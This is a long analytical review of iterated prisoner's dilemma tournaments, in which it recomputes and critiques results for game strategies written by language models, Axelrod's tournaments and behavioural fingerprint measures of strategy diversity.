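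It is possible to work out what happened in these matches from the two tables together. The two players jointly get 6 points when both cooperate, 5 when one defects and 2 when both do. If a and b are their cooperation rates and S is the sum of their average payoffs, the share of rounds in which both cooperate is

m = 1 + 1.5(a + b) − S/2

For GPT-4o's aggressive and cooperative strategies, this gives 1 + 1.5 × 0.63 − 1.82, or about 12%. The other outcomes can be calculated from the cooperation rates. Rounding in the published figures can shift each result by up to three percentage points.

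| Aggressive against cooperative | Both cooperate | Only the aggressive strategy defects | Only the cooperative strategy defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 25% | 13% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 | 5% | 11% | 10% | 74% |

GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 5 points in about a quarter of rounds and 0 about half as often. Claude's aggressive strategies earned 5 and 0 almost equally often, and in three quarters of rounds both sides defected and earned 1.

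Willis and colleagues conclude that Claude was less adept than GPT-4o at writing effective aggressive strategies. The payoffs are consistent with this, but Claude's aggressive strategies may also have done worse because they faced cooperative strategies that were harder to exploit. Claude's cooperative strategies cooperated with aggressors in only 16% of rounds, compared with 37% for GPT-4o's. The two explanations could both be true. Matches between Claude's aggressive strategies and GPT-4o's cooperative ones would help to separate them, but a self-play tournament doesn't include those matches. Matches against human-written programs offer a partial check, and the aggressive strategies of both models scored poorly in them.

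GPT-4o's aggressive strategies also lost points by exploiting others. They earned 2.09 against cooperative opponents, who earned 1.55, whereas two cooperative strategies would have earned 3.00 each. None of the aggressive sets in the 2025 study averaged more than 3 against any attitude, so on average none of them did better by exploiting others than two cooperators do together.

Against an aggressive opponent, however, the default prompt made aggression the better choice. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 1.81 against one another, while cooperative strategies earned 1.55 against them. The same holds for Claude, with 1.56 and 1.41. Suppose a user who expects a mixture of aggressive and cooperative opponents must pick one of these two attitudes. With GPT-4o, the aggressive attitude pays only if more than about 78% of opponents are aggressive, because

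1.81x + 2.09(1 − x) = 1.55x + 3.00(1 − x)

when x, the aggressive share, is 0.78. With Claude the threshold is 91%. A population that is already almost entirely aggressive could therefore stay that way, which is the danger Willis and colleagues see in the default results.

The researchers mistakenly write that, in the largest case of exploitation, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated 12% less than their neutral opponents. The rates in their table are 28% and 42%, a gap of 14 percentage points. The payoffs differ by 0.71 points per round, and each percentage point of difference in cooperation corresponds to 0.05 points, which also implies a gap of about 14 percentage points.

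### Self-critique and prose scenarios

The wording of the request changed the payoffs about as much as the choice of model did. The first two columns below come from matches between aggressive and cooperative strategies. The last three come from matches between strategies with the same attitude.

| | Aggressive earns | Cooperative earns | Margin | Two aggressive earn | Two cooperative earn | Two neutral earn |
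|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 2.09 | 1.55 | 0.54 | 1.81 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| GPT-4o, self-critique | 2.57 | 2.53 | 0.04 | 2.20 | 2.99 | 2.97 |
| GPT-4o, prose | 2.29 | 2.08 | 0.21 | 1.65 | 2.82 | 2.93 |
| Claude 3.5, default | 1.42 | 1.41 | 0.01 | 1.56 | 2.99 | 2.98 |
| Claude 3.5, self-critique | 2.18 | 2.10 | 0.08 | 1.87 | 2.86 | 2.50 |
| Claude 3.5, prose | 2.24 | 2.02 | 0.22 | 1.64 | 2.64 | 2.63 |

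Self-critique raised the payoff of GPT-4o's aggressive strategies against cooperative ones from 2.09 to 2.57. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the aggressive strategies cooperating more. Their explanation is supported by the aggressive strategies' payoff margin over the cooperative ones, which fell from 0.54 to 0.04. The smaller margin means that the aggressive strategies exploited their opponents less, and that the two sides' cooperation rates differed by less than one percentage point.

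The researchers nevertheless regard this improvement as potentially dangerous, because it makes aggressive strategies more viable. The payoffs partly support this concern. Choosing the aggressive attitude against a cooperative opponent lowered a user's payoff by 0.91 points per round under the default prompt but by only 0.42 after self-critique, so more users might choose it. But the harm to the opponent shrank more, from 1.45 points per round to 0.46. After self-critique, cooperative strategies also earned more against aggressive ones (2.53) than aggressive strategies earned against each other (2.20), so aggression was no longer the better reply to aggression. Whether self-critique makes a population worse off depends on how many more users would choose aggression, and head-to-head payoffs don't measure that.

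Willis and colleagues also conclude that self-critique helped aggressive strategies without significantly affecting the others, which is true of GPT-4o but not of Claude. After self-critique, two of Claude's neutral strategies earned 2.50 per round, down from 2.98, and its cooperative strategies earned 2.67 against neutral ones, also down from 2.98. When asked to find faults in a strategy that already cooperated almost perfectly, Claude apparently added rules that broke the cooperation.

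The prose prompt similarly made both models' cooperative strategies do worse against each other than under the default prompt, with Claude's losing 0.35 points per round. It also removed most of the difference between the models' aggressive strategies. Claude's aggressive strategies beat its cooperative ones by 0.22, and GPT-4o's beat its cooperative ones by 0.21, so Claude's apparent weakness at aggression is specific to prompts that describe the game openly. In their discussion, Willis and colleagues therefore limit the claim about GPT-4o's advantage to prompts with game-theoretic language.

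With the self-critique and prose prompts, both models' aggressive strategies scored the lowest of the three types against every kind of opponent, so a user who cared only about points would have no reason to request one.

### What noise does to the payoffs

With 10% noise, payoffs need different reference points, because even two programs that always choose to cooperate average less than 3. Both moves are unchanged in 81% of rounds, exactly one flips in 18%, and both flip in 1%, so these programs average 3 × 0.81 + 2.5 × 0.18 + 1 × 0.01 = 2.89. Two programs that always choose to defect average 1.29. Noise moves two copies of tit for tat through all four outcomes equally often, so they average 2.25.

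| With noise | Aggressive earns | Cooperative earns | Margin | Two aggressive earn | Two cooperative earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 2.17 | 1.69 | 0.48 | 1.52 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, self-critique | 2.47 | 2.37 | 0.10 | 2.18 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o, prose | 2.53 | 2.09 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5, default | 1.45 | 1.53 | −0.08 | 1.51 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5, self-critique | 2.02 | 1.98 | 0.04 | 1.95 | 2.05 |
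| Claude 3.5, prose | 2.42 | 2.19 | 0.23 | 2.19 | 2.51 |

With noise, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned 2.62 against each other under the default prompt. That is more than two copies of tit for tat would earn, so they must have recovered from accidental defections better than tit for tat does. Claude's cooperative strategies earned 2.07, less than tit for tat would. Without noise, the two sets had earned almost the same, 3.00 and 2.99.

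Willis and colleagues infer from Claude's payoffs of about 2 that roughly half of all rounds ended in mutual defection. The true share must be a little lower. Because of noise, the two players make different moves in at least 18% of rounds, and with that many mixed rounds, the average payoff can be 2.07 only if at most 42% of rounds ended in mutual defection. If the players always chose the same move as each other, they would have chosen to defect in about half the rounds, and noise would have flipped some of those choices to cooperation.

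Claude did much better with the prose prompt, under which two cooperative strategies earned 2.51. The researchers suggest that a realistic story helped the model allow for accidents. Payoffs under this prompt ranged only from 2.19 to 2.53, and the researchers conclude that all three attitudes performed and behaved almost alike. But the aggressive strategies still beat the cooperative ones by 0.23 per round, the widest such margin for Claude in any condition.

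Noise reduced the disadvantage of aggression in every case. Without noise, an aggressive strategy from GPT-4o under the default prompt earned 0.91 less than a cooperative one against cooperative opponents. With noise, it earned 0.45 less. For Claude after self-critique, the difference shrank from 0.68 to 0.03. The disadvantage shrank mostly because the cooperative strategies did worse against each other.

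The researchers propose that noise can mask aggression. Without noise, a defection that breaks a run of mutual cooperation must be an attempt to exploit the other player. With noise, it may be an accident, so a strategy that forgives accidents also forgives some deliberate defections. If this were the main effect, aggressive strategies should have gained more from cooperative ones under noise. The margin rose from 0.21 to 0.44 for GPT-4o with the prose prompt, but it shrank in three of the six cases, so the payoffs give the explanation little support in general.

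Willis and colleagues report that, with noise, aggression was the worst choice against every attitude for both models and all prompts. This includes the default prompt, under which aggression had been the better reply to an aggressive opponent without noise. But the printed figures contain one tie: under Claude's prose prompt, aggressive and cooperative strategies both earned 2.19 against aggressive opponents. Several other differences were only 0.02 or 0.03, so small that a new set of 25 strategies could easily change them.

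### Four newer models and an index

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar ran the same kind of tournament with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude under the same three prompt styles. Noisy matches used separate sets of programs, so in this study differences between results with and without noise may partly reflect the different programs.

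To compare the twelve combinations of model and prompt, Zúñiga Bolívar condensed each table of payoffs into an index of differential capabilities. The term "differential capabilities" refers to skills that an AI system could use for either prosocial or antisocial ends. The index is the mean payoff of the aggressive strategies divided by the mean payoff of the cooperative ones, where each mean covers the three kinds of opponent. In the lowest case, the aggressive strategies earned 1.017 against aggressive, 1.079 against cooperative and 1.073 against neutral opponents, while the cooperative ones earned 1.074, 3.000 and 2.900. So:

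index = (1.017 + 1.079 + 1.073) / (1.074 + 3.000 + 2.900) = 0.454

Self-critique raised the index for all four models. The two highest values, both with self-critique, were 0.925 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.913 for Claude 4.6. Most values under the default and prose prompts were between 0.45 and 0.82.

The same formula applied to the payoffs from 2025 gives:

| | Mean aggressive payoff | Mean cooperative payoff | Index |
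|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 2.05 | 2.51 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, self-critique | 2.47 | 2.84 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o, prose | 2.10 | 2.60 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5, default | 1.47 | 2.46 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5, self-critique | 2.03 | 2.54 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5, prose | 2.02 | 2.44 | 0.83 |

Self-critique raised the index for all six models across the two studies, the most consistent effect of any prompt style in the self-play results. Under the default and prose prompts, the newer models didn't score systematically higher than the older ones, as Zúñiga Bolívar also notes.

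### What the index hides

A ratio of average payoffs doesn't show which strategies gained at the expense of others. GPT-4o had nearly the same index with the default prompt (0.82) as with the prose prompt (0.81). Under the default prompt, aggressive strategies beat cooperative ones by 0.54 points per round, and the cooperative strategies earned 1.55. Under the prose prompt, the margin was 0.21 and the cooperative strategies earned 2.08. The highest of the six indices, 0.87, was for a set of aggressive strategies that scored almost the same as their cooperative opponents.

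An index close to 1 can also mean that the aggressive strategies are hardly aggressive. If a model ignored the requested attitude and wrote the same 25 programs every time, its index would be exactly 1. Zúñiga Bolívar reports the difference between the average cooperation rates of cooperative and aggressive strategies, which helps to check for this. For Claude 4.6, the difference fell from 0.56 under the default prompt to 0.16 after self-critique, when the index reached 0.913. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 0.32 to 0.17, and for the other two models from 0.61 to 0.52 and from 0.63 to 0.47. The index rose as the strategies for the two attitudes became more alike, so the rise doesn't show greater skill at exploitation.

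Zúñiga Bolívar partly interprets it that way, writing that self-critique improves aggressive capabilities and may raise the risk that aggressive strategies take over. That risk is a separate question, which depends on how strategies spread. The payoffs from 2025 are evidence against the claim about capabilities, at least for GPT-4o, because self-critique nearly eliminated the margin that its aggressive strategies had over cooperative ones.

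The index also depends heavily on the opponents. If the aggressive strategy is always defect and the cooperative and neutral strategies are both tit for tat, always defect earns about 1 against everyone, while tit for tat earns about 1 against always defect and 3 otherwise. The index is then 3/7, or 0.43. If the cooperative strategy is instead always cooperate, always defect earns 1, 5 and 1 against always defect, always cooperate and tit for tat, while always cooperate earns 0, 3 and 3. The index is then 7/6, or 1.17, so the same aggressive program appears almost three times as capable.

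The lowest index in the May study, 0.454, came from a case that closely resembles a match between always defect and tit for tat. The aggressive strategies earned 1.079 and their cooperative opponents earned 1.074, so there was practically no exploitation in either direction. The index was low because the aggressive strategies defected nearly all the time and their opponents quickly did the same.

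Several of these problems would disappear if researchers published the aggressive and cooperative payoffs for that one pairing next to the index. Readers could then see how much the aggressor and the opponent each lose from the aggression, and the margin between them. Publishing the full table of nine payoffs would be even better, because the index omits what the neutral strategies earned.

### How far the two studies are comparable

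Zúñiga Bolívar says the May study used a protocol identical to the original's. The prompts, attitudes and number of strategies match, but each provider's own model wrote the code in May, whereas GPT-4o wrote it for both models in 2025. This change complicates comparisons over time as well as between providers. If Claude 4.6's programs behave differently from Claude 3.5's, the cause may be a difference in the models' plans or in how Claude 4.6 and GPT-4o turned those plans into code.

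Under the default prompt, Claude 3.5's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other in 21% of rounds and Claude 4.6's in 0%, to two decimal places, although Zúñiga Bolívar likens the two sets of strategies to each other. Two aggressive strategies from Claude 3.5 earned 1.56 each, whereas strategies that almost never cooperate earn about 1. The older programs sometimes tried to escape from mutual defection, while the newer ones almost never succeeded, if they tried at all. The two models' simulated populations ended up looking very similar despite this difference in how the programs played their matches.

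At the other extreme, Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other in 41% of rounds. With the default prompt, the gap between its cooperative and aggressive strategies was 0.32, compared with 0.56 to 0.63 for the other three newer models. The same calculation gives about 0.51 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.5. Zúñiga Bolívar calls Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap consistently the lowest of the four, but it was lowest only with the default prompt and on average over the three prompts. With the prose prompt, its gap was 0.42, while two other models had gaps of 0.41 and 0.28. After self-critique, Claude 4.6's gap was slightly smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

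More seriously, the first version of the May paper used incomplete sets for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 21 strategies instead of 75 for the prose prompt and only 7 for self-critique. Zúñiga Bolívar generated complete sets and reran the tournaments for the second version, whose figures replace the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro then replaced Claude 4.6 as the model with the highest index, but the overall conclusions stayed the same.

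Both studies rest on a single set of 75 strategies for each combination of model and prompt, so Zúñiga Bolívar limits the conclusions to those sets. The difference between an index of 0.925 and one of 0.913 is too small to rank two models. Larger contrasts are more reliable. For example, cooperative strategies almost never defected against each other without noise under the default prompt in 2025, and the index rose after self-critique in all six models. These results come from matches between two players. In larger groups, Willis and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when each agent puts its own gain first.

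## Tournaments against strategies written by people

Strategies written by the same model may share conventions that raise their scores against each other. If a model's cooperative programs all open with cooperation and never defect unprovoked, each earns 3 points per round against the others, whether it would retaliate against a hostile opponent or keep cooperating with it. Scores from a self-play tournament therefore don't show which of these programs can be exploited.

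The 2004 tournament that marked the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's contests is an extreme example. Its rules allowed several entries per team, and a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that could recognise each other. As Glynatsi and Knight recount, the programs colluded to raise one member's score, and three of them took the top places in a field of more than 200. The Southampton team planned the collusion, but programs written by the same language model could share conventions without any plan, because the same model wrote them all.

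### A field of 11 standard programs

Willis and colleagues therefore entered their models' strategies in a tournament against 11 programs written by people, which Bruno Beaufils and colleagues had used in 1996. These included tit for tat and a program that moves at random. For each model, the researchers added three players, one for each attitude, and before every match they picked each player's program at random from the 25 for that attitude. They ran the tournament 200 times, so each of the model's programs met each of the 11 opponents about eight times.

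The cooperative and neutral players did well with both models, and the aggressive ones did poorly. The paper shows the scores only in plots, so the order is clear but the margins are not. The researchers then repeated the test with GPT-4o's self-critique strategies, because these included the aggressive strategies that had done best in self-play. This time the aggressive player did much better against the human-written programs too. In self-play, the improvement had come from more cooperation, which may also explain it here.

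These results are evidence that the cooperative strategies don't depend entirely on meeting others written by the same model. But the 11 programs are standard ones from the research literature, and both models drew on that literature when they wrote their strategies, so the opponents may already have been familiar to them. Willis and colleagues also point out that aggressive strategies might do better against a different set of opponents.

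### Why the scores of the three attitudes vary so much

The three attitudes' scores typically varied more between tournaments than those of many human-written programs. A fixed program without random choices gets the same score every time it plays another such program, but an attitude's score also depends on which of its 25 programs is drawn.

Suppose a player draws a program at random for each match, and half the programs in its set always earn 3 points per round while the other half always earn 1. The standard deviation of its score in a single match is then 1 point. For its average over the 13 matches against the other players in this tournament, the standard deviation is 1/√13, or 0.28. Most tournament averages therefore lie between about 1.4 and 2.6, centered on 2, although no program in the set averages 2 points in a match. If the player kept one program for the whole tournament, its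 average would be either 3 or 1, and the two types would be easy to see.

A wide spread is therefore not evidence that individual programs behave erratically. Willis and colleagues found that some programs in a set were much more effective than others, but their plots show only the combined scores. Someone who deploys a single program gets that program's score, which could be far from the median for its attitude.

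### How one opponent can change the order

A program's rank in a tournament depends on which others take part, even if no program changes its behaviour. The payoffs below, for the five reference strategies, show this. Each strategy plays the other four in a long match, first with always cooperate among the five and then with a second tit for tat replacing it.

| Points per round | With always cooperate | With a second tit for tat instead |
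|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Always defect | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Tit for tat | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Always cooperate | 1.88 | – |
| Random | 1.81 | 1.38 |

The strategy "always defect" shares first place if the tournament includes an unconditional cooperator it can exploit, but otherwise finishes ahead of only the random strategy. An aggressive strategy's poor rank among 11 programs could also depend on how many of them it can exploit.

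### Axelrod's second tournament, run again

Tit for tat owes much of its reputation to Axelrod's tournaments. The code for the 63 programs in the second tournament survives, but the final code that ran the tournament does not. Knight and colleagues got the old Fortran programs running on modern computers and connected them to the Axelrod library, so they could use the originals instead of rewriting them from descriptions.

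Each pair originally played five matches. Axelrod's report lists only four of the lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds), but it gives the average as 151, so the fifth must be about 156. Axelrod ran this tournament only once. When Knight and colleagues ran it 25,000 times, tit for tat won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so it could have won in 1980 with different random numbers. Borufsen's program mostly plays like tit for tat, but it can break out of cycles of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether its opponent seems random or mostly defects.

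The mix of programs suited tit for tat. The programs cooperated 75% of the time on average, and only those near the bottom of the ranking cooperated in less than half of rounds. The entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. So programs written by many different people can also share conventions.

A set of strategies written by people can also contain less variety than its size suggests. Axelrod found that a program's scores against five of the others almost determined its overall score. In the reconstruction, a linear formula based on scores against the same five opponents accounts for 96% of the variation in average scores.

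Knight and colleagues also added every combination of up to four library strategies from a pool of 209, for a total of nearly 79 million tournaments.

| Newcomers | Won by tit for tat | Won by Borufsen's program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% |

Tit for tat won 63% of single runs with the original field, in which luck matters. With one newcomer added and scores averaged over 250 repetitions, it won for 177 of the 209 possible newcomers, or 85%. The researchers write that one newcomer substantially increases tit for tat's chance of winning, but the two percentages measure different things. Tit for tat also had the highest average score in the original field, so by the same method it would have won with no newcomers. Adding one newcomer therefore keeps it from winning in 15% of cases. The researchers don't explain why its share of wins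 rises again with four newcomers.

Knight and colleagues take these results as a sign that tit for tat is robust. In *A new preprint*, one of them argues that the results instead show how well the original field suited tit for tat, and that it is a mistake to generalise from that tournament. The second reading seems better supported, because 94% of the strategies are still from Axelrod's tournament, even after four were added. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, had already found that tit for tat's success depends on the tournament's design, the criterion of success and the payoffs.

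### The Axelrod library and a field of 272

For decades, researchers tended to test new strategies against a few opponents they chose themselves, partly because many published strategies came without usable code. The Axelrod library addresses this with open code and automated tests that check whether each strategy behaves as intended. It had just over 136 strategies when *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) described it. Researchers use its strategies as opponents for language models that choose each move, as in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025).

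Knight and colleagues ran a tournament that combined the 63 original programs with the 209 from the library. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 won with 2.802 points per round, and 11 of the top 15 were strategies that researchers had trained by computer. Borufsen's program was the best of the originals, in 16th place with 2.735 points per round, and tit for tat finished below it.

Harper and colleagues had produced these trained strategies. The winner is a table with 64 entries, one for each combination of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the strategy's own last two moves. An evolutionary algorithm fills in such tables. By default, it starts with 40 candidates and scores each against the library's strategies. It keeps the best 10, makes altered copies of them, and repeats this for 500 generations. In their 2017 tournament, trained strategies took the top 11 places, and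 tit for tat won none of the repetitions.

The best of the trained strategies never defect first. They cooperate with other strong strategies and retaliate quickly against weak ones. But they had an advantage in these tournaments because they faced many of the opponents they had trained against. Harper and colleagues note that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. In the tournament with 272 strategies, about three quarters came from the library.

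Noise, a chance that a move is flipped, changes the ranking again. With 1% noise, the original 63 programs cooperated 65% of the time instead of 75%, and Borufsen's program came 10th, ahead of tit for tat. In the field of 272, the best original program placed 16th without noise, 5th with 1% noise and 3rd with 5%. Some programs from 1980 had mechanisms that helped little in Axelrod's cooperative field but were useful when moves could be flipped.

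### What winning strategies have in common

*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) presents a revised analysis of the tournaments collected in the 2020 study, looking for traits that help a strategy against many different sets of opponents. Each trial drew 3 to 195 strategies and a match length of 1 to 200 rounds at random, then ran four types of tournament. The researchers measured success by normalised rank, which is 0 for the winner and 1 for last place. In the 2020 study, tit for tat had a median rank of 0.34 in fixed-length tournaments without noise, so about a third of the field typically finished ahead of it. The best strategy had a median of 0.007.

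The table shows how strongly some traits correlate with success. The signs are reversed from the paper's, so a positive number means that the trait goes with a better rank.

| Trait | Fixed length | Up to 10% noise | Up to 10% chance of ending each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after mutual cooperation | +0.50 | +0.21 | +0.34 |
| Cooperates after the opponent alone defected | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.46 |
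| Cooperates after mutual defection | −0.41 | −0.55 | −0.43 |
| Overall cooperation rate | +0.32 | −0.30 | +0.06 |

Successful strategies maintain mutual cooperation and are reluctant to cooperate after a defection. Winners often cooperated after about half the rounds in which only the opponent had defected, but tournaments without noise also had a cluster of winners that almost never did. A high overall cooperation rate is associated with success only in matches of fixed length without noise.

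In most types of tournament, the winner cooperated about as often as the average strategy in the field. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this explains tit for tat's early success, since a strategy that copies its opponents cooperates at close to the average rate and is rarely exploited. Matching the average isn't enough, though, because a program that cooperated at random at the same rate would match it too, and defectors could exploit it freely.

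The 2020 study found that strategies should cooperate only a tenth as often as the median when a match can end after any round. That result included ending probabilities up to 100%, so many matches lasted only a round or two. When the probability is limited to 10%, the link between cooperation and rank almost disappears, and many winners cooperate at the average rate. None of the 15 best strategies without the 10% limit are among the 15 best with it, either in noisy matches or in matches that can end after any round.

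Glynatsi and colleagues advise designers to cooperate first unless matches are short or noisy, retaliate in short matches, be generous under noise, be clever and "a little bit envious", and adapt to the mix of opponents. The advice about envy has the weakest support. It relies on the finding that successful strategies behave more like zero-determinant strategies, but the researchers measure this only by the size of the fitting error, which is also small for Always Defect, a strategy that extorts nobody.

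No strategy did well in every type of tournament, but two came close to dominating one type each, with a median rank of 0 (first place). DBS, a program people designed for noisy matches, did so in tournaments with noise of up to 10%. Evolved FSM 16, a trained strategy, did so in tournaments where matches had up to a 10% chance of ending after each round. According to the paper, DBS won every tournament with noise of up to 10% that it entered, but a median rank of 0 means only that it won at least half of them.

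### Rank and exploitability

A strategy's tournament score is its average score against the opponents present, all weighted equally. Its exploitability depends only on the opponent that plays the best reply to it, and that opponent may not be in the tournament.

Danny Champion's program did well in Axelrod's second tournament, even though an opponent who knows its rule can exploit it. It came second in 1980 and 12th in a later reconstruction of the tournament, which corrected a bug in its code. The program cooperates for ten rounds and plays tit for tat for the next fifteen. After that, it defects only if the opponent has just defected and has cooperated in less than 60% of all rounds, and even then only some of the time. An opponent can therefore defect in 40% of rounds without provoking retaliation after round 25. In a long match, the opponent then scores about 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 points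 per round, and Champion's program scores about 1.8.

In the reconstructed tournament, Champion's program averaged 2.79 points and tit for tat averaged 2.88. The gap is small because few opponents took much advantage of the program's tolerance. Against an opponent who knows the code, tit for tat still earns almost 3.

Any of the cooperative strategies from GPT-4o and Claude could also contain a rule as easy to exploit as Champion's. They did well against 11 programs, but the people who wrote those programs had never seen these strategies. Finding out requires searching for an opponent that exploits a particular strategy, for example by having a model read the strategy's code before it writes its own, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

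## Testing every possible history to measure diversity

A tournament only shows how a program behaves in the situations its opponents create. In a short game, researchers can instead put the program in every situation that could arise. Willis and colleagues did this in the revised version of their group study to measure how much the programs in a set differ from one another and how much the requested attitude changes what a model writes.

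### How the fingerprint works

The test uses a group of four and a game of seven rounds. After each round, a player learns only how many of its three opponents cooperated, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. There is one possible history before the first round (an empty one), 4 before the second, 16 before the third, and so on:

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,461

The researchers ran each program 30 times on every history and recorded how often it cooperated in the next round. The list of 5,461 cooperation rates is the program's behavioural fingerprint. If a program makes no random choices, its fingerprint contains only zeros and ones. The researchers did this for all 512 strategies for each model, attitude and game.

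The group games normally last 20 rounds, but a 20-round game has about 275 billion possible histories leading up to the last round alone, so the test is shorter. It misses any rule that takes effect later. For example, a seven-round test could not distinguish Danny Champion's program, which cooperates for its first ten rounds, from one that always cooperates.

The test also covers only one group size. The 40% rule in Claude Haiku 4.5's altruistic program never applies in a group of four, but it applies in a group of 16 when two or three of the 15 opponents cooperated. Two programs with identical fingerprints can therefore behave differently in larger groups.

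### Measuring the spread of a set

A fingerprint can be treated as a point in a space with 5,461 dimensions, and a set of programs as a cloud of such points. Three measures describe these clouds:

- The mean pairwise distance is the average straight-line distance between two programs in a set, divided by the expected distance between two lists of random numbers from 0 to 1. For 5,461 entries, the divisor is about √(5,461/6), or 30.2.
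- The separation between two attitudes is the distance between the average fingerprints of the two sets, divided by the typical distance of a program from its own set's average.
- The participation ratio estimates how many independent directions a set varies in. It is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one direction. Five equally important directions give a ratio of 5, while a single dominant direction gives a ratio close to 1.

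Suppose half the programs in a set always cooperate and half always defect. Two programs of different kinds differ by 1 in each of the 5,461 entries, so the distance between them is √5,461 = 73.9, or 2.45 after the division. Two programs of the same kind have a distance of zero, and about half of all pairs are mixed, so the mean pairwise distance is about 1.22. All the variation lies along one line, from always defect to always cooperate, so the participation ratio is 1.

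Here are the values for this set and some others, without sampling error:

| Set of 512 programs | Mean pairwise distance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Half always cooperate, half always defect | 1.22 | 1 |
| Random movers, with cooperation probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Two independent either-or choices, each governing half the histories | 1.48 | 2 |
| Three independent either-or choices, each governing a third | 1.59 | 3 |
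| A separate coin toss for every history, fixed in advance for each program | 1.73 | Over 400 |

A set can therefore have a distance above 1 without containing many kinds of strategy. The first set has only two kinds but scores higher than the second, in which all 512 programs are different. The last row is near the maximum distance, so sets with very few kinds of behaviour take up most of the scale.

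The participation ratio has the opposite weakness, because it does not depend on the size of the differences. In 30 runs, a program that cooperates half the time might cooperate 13 times on one history and 17 on another. From sampling error alone, a set of 512 identical coin-flipping programs would have a mean distance of about 0.3 and a participation ratio in the hundreds. The error matters most for sets whose programs are very similar and make many random choices.

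Separation depends on both the gap between the two sets' averages and the spread within each set. If 75% of the collective programs always cooperate and the rest always defect, and the selfish set has the reverse mixture, the separation is 1.15. With 90% instead of 75%, it is 2.67. Two sets with the same average have zero separation, even if no program in one behaves like any program in the other. This happens, for example, when half the programs in one set always cooperate and half always defect, while every program in the other set chooses each move by coin flip.

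To plot the sets, Willis and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most. In the first version of the study, the horizontal axis captured 65.5% of the variance and roughly followed how much a program cooperates. The vertical axis, which captured 9.0%, separated programs that cooperate when more opponents cooperated in the last round from those that cooperate when more opponents defected. The remaining quarter of the variance doesn't appear in the plot, so two programs that look close together may still differ. These percentages imply a participation ratio between 2.2 and 2.3 for all the plotted programs together.

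### The weight of the last round

The last round accounts for 4,096 of the 5,461 histories (75%), the last two rounds together for 94%, and the first round for only one history. Two programs that are identical except that one always cooperates in the last round and the other always defects have a normalised distance of 2.12, compared with 0.03 for two that differ only in their first move. But when programs play a game, the first move can affect every later round, while the last move affects only that round's payoffs.

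The size of this effect can be calculated from the published code of the typical programs for the public goods game. The table shows how often each program cooperates across all possible histories before a given round.

| Typical program | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Average of fingerprint | Average if every round counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, collective | 100% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 78% |
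| Claude Haiku 4.5, selfish | 0% | 0% | 19% | 0% | 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, collective | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 31% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, selfish | 0% | 31% | 55% | 0% | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, collective | 100% | 75% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, selfish | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 2% | 8% |

Gemini's typical collective program cooperates less than its typical selfish program in round 6. It still cooperates more on average, mainly because it sometimes cooperates in the last round and the selfish program never does. For Claude's two typical programs, the last round accounts for 85% of the squared distance between their fingerprints, but it would account for 18% if every round counted equally.

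The fingerprint also gives rare histories the same weight as common ones. In a group that cooperates throughout, only one of the 4,096 histories before the last round occurs. Even opponents who choose at random wouldn't produce the histories equally often. Three players who toss coins all cooperate an eighth of the time, but all three cooperate in a quarter of the fingerprint's entries for each round.

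In the common pool resource game, a program's own moves also affect the stock. If no opponent cooperates in the first round, the stock falls to 5.5 when the program cooperates and to 0 when it defects. For a program that always defects, the stock is already empty in 82% of the histories before the last round. Its next move then doesn't affect anyone's payoff, but it counts as much as any other move in the fingerprint.

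### How three models differ

Collective programs cooperated more than selfish ones in nearly every comparison Willis and colleagues made between rounds. The exception was the common pool game, where Claude's selfish programs cooperated more than its collective ones in later rounds. The researchers think the selfish programs were responding to low stocks that their own earlier defections had helped cause. If so, they cooperated to save a stock that selfish players also need, not because they had become more generous.

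The selfish programs of all three models almost always defected in the last round. Among the collective programs, only Gemini's strongly showed this pattern, and only in the public goods and common pool games.

Gemini's selfish and collective programs differed less in how much they cooperated than those of the other models. Its selfish programs were the most cooperative of any model's, and its collective programs were the least. Its selfish programs were also far more likely to cooperate in the first round, which the researchers consider an important reason why Gemini's groups did well. Yet Gemini's typical selfish program for the public goods game, the one closest to the set's average, defects in the first round. This can happen because the first move is only one of the 5,461 entries compared.

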